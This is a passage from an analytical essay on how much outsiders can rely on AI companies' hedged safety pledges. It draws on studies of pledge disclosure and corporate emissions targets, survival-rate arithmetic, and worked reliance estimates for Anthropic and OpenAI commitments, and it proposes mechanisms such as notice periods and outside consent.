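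Wording doesn't explain much of the difference in scores between promises either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The promise to reward outsiders who find flaws was about as concrete, but companies scored only 34% on it. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero. (The paper gives the average there as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) The highest score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models.

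These scores measure what companies disclosed, not everything they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero, and most of the commitments did not require publication. The study also has no earlier measurement for comparison, so it does not show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour or how long any change lasted.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, and their material includes one that became more precise. The July 2023 text compared models with the "current industry frontier", which was ambiguous. The September version replaced this with the best model the signatory had produced, so each company could at least tell which models were covered.

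### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Corporate climate pledges are a much larger sample with known outcomes. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It used the firms' reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a main category of emissions.

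| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared: no outcome reported by 2021 | 320 | 31% |

Emissions targets disappeared more than three times as often as they openly failed. Some firms had replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years. But firms would have missed 63% of the vanished targets that the researchers could check against reported emissions. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so Covid was not the main reason.

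The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted missing the target in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant decline in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage after a failure, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. Firms' ratings and coverage had improved when they first announced the targets, though. A firm could therefore gain from making a promise and lose little by missing it, and might attract criticism only if it reported the failure itself.

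The 61% success rate cannot be applied to AI pledges. An emissions target is a number to reach by a certain year, and firms can measure their progress with established methods. Most AI pledges in the table are open-ended restraints, which can become harder to keep every year as rivals advance. The climate study did not code hedges, so it offers no evidence on whether revision clauses or soft verbs affect whether a pledge is kept. AI companies are also few and closely watched, so Anthropic could not have dropped its promise to pause as quietly as an ordinary manufacturer could drop an emissions target.

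AI companies' pledges also seem to disappear quietly. Companies amended ten of the twelve weakened pledges in the table without clearly breaching them first, and Zhu's figures suggest that companies often leave such amendments out of their explanations. The climate targets also had a number and a date, yet nearly a third disappeared. Most people did not check the pledges later, although precise wording helps those who do.

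Targets disappeared more often where the law required firms to disclose environmental information (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, though countries with such laws differ in many other ways. SB 53 could create a similar incentive because it penalises companies for breaching their commitments but not for openly amending them.

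## How much to discount a hedged pledge

An outsider can use these counts to estimate how much to rely on a particular pledge. To do this, they multiply the probabilities that the pledge is still in force when they need it, that it covers the case without an exception, and that the company then obeys it.

reliance = P(in force) × P(covers the case) × P(obeyed)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The probability that the company obeys the pledge, for example, assumes that the pledge is in force and covers the case. The three probabilities can therefore be multiplied even if they are related. Moderate doubts add up quickly, so invented figures of 70%, 80% and 90% give a reliance of only about 50%.

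Splitting the estimate also stops people from discounting the same hedge twice, because each kind of hedge mainly affects one of the probabilities.

| Probability | Hedges that lower it | Other things that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Revision clause, temporal hedge | A planned rewrite; a document the company often reopens |
| Covers the case | Exception clause, competitor clause, deferred standard | Narrow scope words; footnotes |
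| Obeyed | Soft verb | A vague standard; a high cost; no way for outsiders to check |

Footnotes are easy to miss. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a footnote under which models derived from a model below the High danger level ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found no mention of it in the framework's list of changes.

### How long pledges last

The chance that a pledge is still in force can be estimated from past pledges. One pledge watched for one year is a pledge-year.

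yearly risk = pledges weakened ÷ pledge-years observed

survival = exp(−yearly risk × years)

The formula is exponential because each year's risk applies only to the pledges that remain. The 22 coded pledges add up to about 36 pledge-years if we use the midpoint of each uncertain range and stop counting a pledge once it was weakened, disputed or met. Companies weakened 12 of the 22 pledges, so the yearly risk is 12/36, or 0.33.

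A second estimate uses Zhu's data. The pledge-years for each of the twelve revisions are the number of commitments in the older version multiplied by the years until the newer one appeared. This method leaves out unrevised frameworks, so it overstates the risk. The last row of the table adds five such frameworks, counted up to September 2026, assuming 45 commitments in each, about Zhu's average.

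| Sample | Weakened | Pledge-years | Yearly risk | Unweakened after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 22 coded pledges | 12 | 36 | 0.33 | 52% |
| Commitments in Zhu's twelve revisions | 230 | 423 | 0.54 | 34% |
| The same, plus five unrevised frameworks | 230 | About 800 | 0.29 | 56% |

A pledge in a safety framework therefore seems to have between a one-in-three and a slightly better than even chance of lasting two years. With only 12 weakenings, chance alone could put two-year survival for the coded pledges between about 30% and 70%. The uncertainty is larger than that range, because companies often weaken several pledges in one revision and many of the 22 pledges are well known for having failed.

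An estimate for one narrow type of pledge will rest on even fewer cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies weakened 5 pledges of some type in 40 pledge-years. The yearly risk is then 0.125, and a pledge has a 78% chance of lasting two years without being weakened. But five events are compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from 0.04 to 0.29, which puts the two-year chance anywhere from 92% to 56%.

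### Pledges that begin to bind

The average survival rate of pledges overstates how much protection they give, because companies tend to drop pledges when keeping them becomes burdensome, which is usually when outsiders need them. In a hypothetical set of 100 pledges, 80 never require the company to do anything it dislikes, and all 80 survive. The other 20 become burdensome, and the company drops 15 of them. The overall survival rate is 85%, but the rate among the burdensome pledges is only 25%.

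One way to allow for this is to raise the yearly risk for a pledge that is about to constrain the company. If the risk in the illustration tripled from 0.125 to 0.375, two-year survival would fall from 78% to 47%. Because the estimate is based on only five events, that 47% could be anywhere from 17% to 78%.

The factor of three is a guess. The coded table records how burdensome each pledge was but not when it became so. Tripling the table's own rate would be wrong because many of its pledges had already become burdensome. The record does suggest raising the estimated risk before a pledge becomes burdensome. Anthropic and Google DeepMind weakened all four of the pledges whose heavy burden was still to come. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework as its models were, in Axios' words, "approaching or reaching" the framework's thresholds.

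### Whether a pledge covers the case and the company obeys it

There are no useful statistics on whether a pledge covers a given case, so an outsider has to describe the situation they are worried about and read the text to see whether the company would owe them anything in that situation.

The best starting point for estimating how likely a company is to keep a pledge is its own record. In the study by Wang and colleagues of companies' commitments to the White House, the average score was 53% and OpenAI's was 83%. These scores probably understate how well companies kept their promises, because they count only what companies disclosed. But they also come mostly from promises that were easy to keep, which biases them upward.

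### Two current pledges

The two pledges below have different hedges. For each, the outsider wants to know how much the pledge will protect them over the next year. Most of the percentages are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

In a competitor clause, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company is in the lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

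1. In force: the two rates from Zhu's data give one-year survival of 58% and 75%. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold on which this duty depends. The pledge may be about to bind, so 50% seems fair.
2. Covers the case: Anthropic needs "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". But Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have that evidence. It must also match careful competitors, but only with strong evidence about every one of them. For the two duties together, 10% is a reasonable guess.
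3. Obeyed: Anthropic has just delayed a model by at least six weeks without any duty to do so. A required delay could be much longer, though, and its own executives judge the safety argument. Say 70%.

The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 4%.

OpenAI sets a deferred standard when it promises to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level in AI self-improvement until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

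1. In force: OpenAI is already rewriting the framework, so the average rate is the wrong guide. When it last did so, 11 of the 41 commitments that Zhu traced came through without being weakened, or 27%. If the new version has a 90% chance of appearing within the year, the halt has a 34% chance of surviving (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27).
2. Covers the case: the halt ends as soon as OpenAI specifies the safeguards. With Astra, it announced the Critical finding and the sufficiency of its safeguards on the same day. Self-improvement may be harder to write a standard for, so the chance of a halt lasting more than a few days might be 30%.
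3. Obeyed: OpenAI held back its largest training run for Astra but continued smaller ones. Say 60%.

The result is 0.34 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 6%.

| Pledge | All low guesses | Central guesses | All high guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: delay | 35% × 3% × 50% = 0.5% | 4% | 75% × 30% × 90% = 20% |
| OpenAI: halt | 20% × 10% × 40% = 0.8% | 6% | 60% × 60% × 80% = 29% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't establish that OpenAI's pledge is better. Even with generous guesses, neither pledge deserves much reliance. That doesn't mean the companies will be reckless. Anthropic could delay a model for reasons unrelated to this clause, as it did in November.

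The steps are more useful than the totals because they show which part of a pledge needs strengthening. Anthropic already says it "will" delay, so a firmer verb would add almost nothing, but its pledge would be much stronger if the trigger applied whenever the company could not assess its rivals' safeguards. OpenAI would improve its pledge most by promising to keep the halt in place throughout the rewrite and by publishing the Critical standard before it has a model that needs one.

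### Why discounting every hedge is a poor rule

Google's hedged list lasted years longer than OpenAI's flatly worded military ban, so a simpler method of distrusting any hedged pledge and taking flat promises at face value would have favoured the shorter-lived one. The coded table seems to support that method, but probably because the revision clauses come from documents that companies regularly reopen.

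The larger problem is that if many readers discounted hedged pledges, companies would have reason to remove the hedges. Suppose Alder writes "We will never allow military use", while Birch writes "We do not allow military use. We may change this rule, with 60 days' notice and our reasons." Readers who discount hedges will trust Alder more, although Alder can delete its sentence overnight. Birch would then have reason to remove its second sentence. That would leave it at least as free to change the rule as before, and its customers would know less.

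Some hedges are harmful. The word "currently" and exception clauses justify discounting a pledge because outsiders may never learn that the company has used them. OpenAI's competitor clause justifies a smaller discount because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it, and a revision clause justifies very little discount if the company publishes every change.

It makes more sense to discount a pledge according to how easily the company can amend it. Companies can game this rule too, but only by making their pledges harder to change, which is what outsiders want. The evidence for the rule is thin, since only one of the coded pledges needed outside consent to change. The five announcements in the table also fit it poorly, because announcements are very easy to abandon, yet companies have not clearly weakened any of these. How often a company reopens a document seems to matter too, so an outsider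 should look at both.

### What to ask for instead of firmer adjectives

Customers can ask for advance notice of changes. Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into effect on 12 November, giving customers 35 days' notice. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarises the changes and gives reasons for them. Anthropic also offers to email customers when the policy changes. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest version. A written promise of such notice would be more reliable than the habit of giving it, because a customer who was guaranteed 35 days and had heard nothing could put the chance that the rule stays in force for the next 35 days close to 100%.

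A notice period prevents a company from quickly removing a harmful rule, such as a ban that blocks defensive security work. It should apply only to loosening, so that the company can still tighten a rule at once. Someone would then have to decide which changes loosen a rule, and Anthropic described most of its October changes as clarifications.

Regulators can ask for marked-up copies that show what changed. The justification California requires need not list every change. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. In the one small revision he checked, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Marked-up copies take almost no effort to produce, but readers have to separate the important edits from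 the trivial ones.

Companies should keep every dated copy, because the text can change while the version number stays the same. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. In one of these replacements, from March 2025, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

A large customer can ask for a contract that fixes the rules or safeguards it relies on for the length of the deal, with a right to leave and get its money back if the supplier weakens them. OpenAI's surveillance terms for the Department of War, for example, are in a contract. Fixing the rules this way puts the chance that they stay in force close to 100% for the term, so the main worry is whether the supplier obeys them. The supplier has to run different rules for different customers and will probably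 charge for it. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such a contract. A supplier that insists on firm terms can also lose the customer, as Anthropic did when it refused the Department's terms.

Requiring an outside party's consent is the strongest protection against amendment and the hardest to get. Anthropic has a limited form of it. According to GovAI, its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves some Risk Reports. Regulators and investors could ask Anthropic to require the Trust's consent for any change that loosens the policy. Anthropic would then have to share confidential evidence with the trustees and wait for their decision, and they might block a sensible change. Anthropic might also promise less to begin with.

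Outsiders can ask for access to a company to raise the chance that it obeys its pledges. Anthropic granted such access in September 2026, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). An agreement with a minimum term, and a right for the evaluators to tell the public if Anthropic ended it early, would give them more security than the word "permanent" does. Outside access also makes leaks and theft more likely, because more people can see sensitive systems.

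A company that is still testing a commitment can at least promise to keep it until a set date. Anthropic says its 14-day wait before using a new model in research is experimental, and Amodei wrote that "we hope to formalize" the company's voluntary steps over time. Anthropic could promise to keep the wait until, say, the end of June 2027 and then publish what it had learned. It would give up the freedom to stop early if the wait proved useless, but that is a small loss when the wait is only 14 days.

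Employees have the most influence before they join. Amodei tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. A candidate could use the same influence to ask for notice before a safety pledge changes and for a protected way to report breaches. Anthropic has had a written policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy since at least December 2025. A candidate who asks may lose the offer, and asking works best for people whom several companies want to hire.
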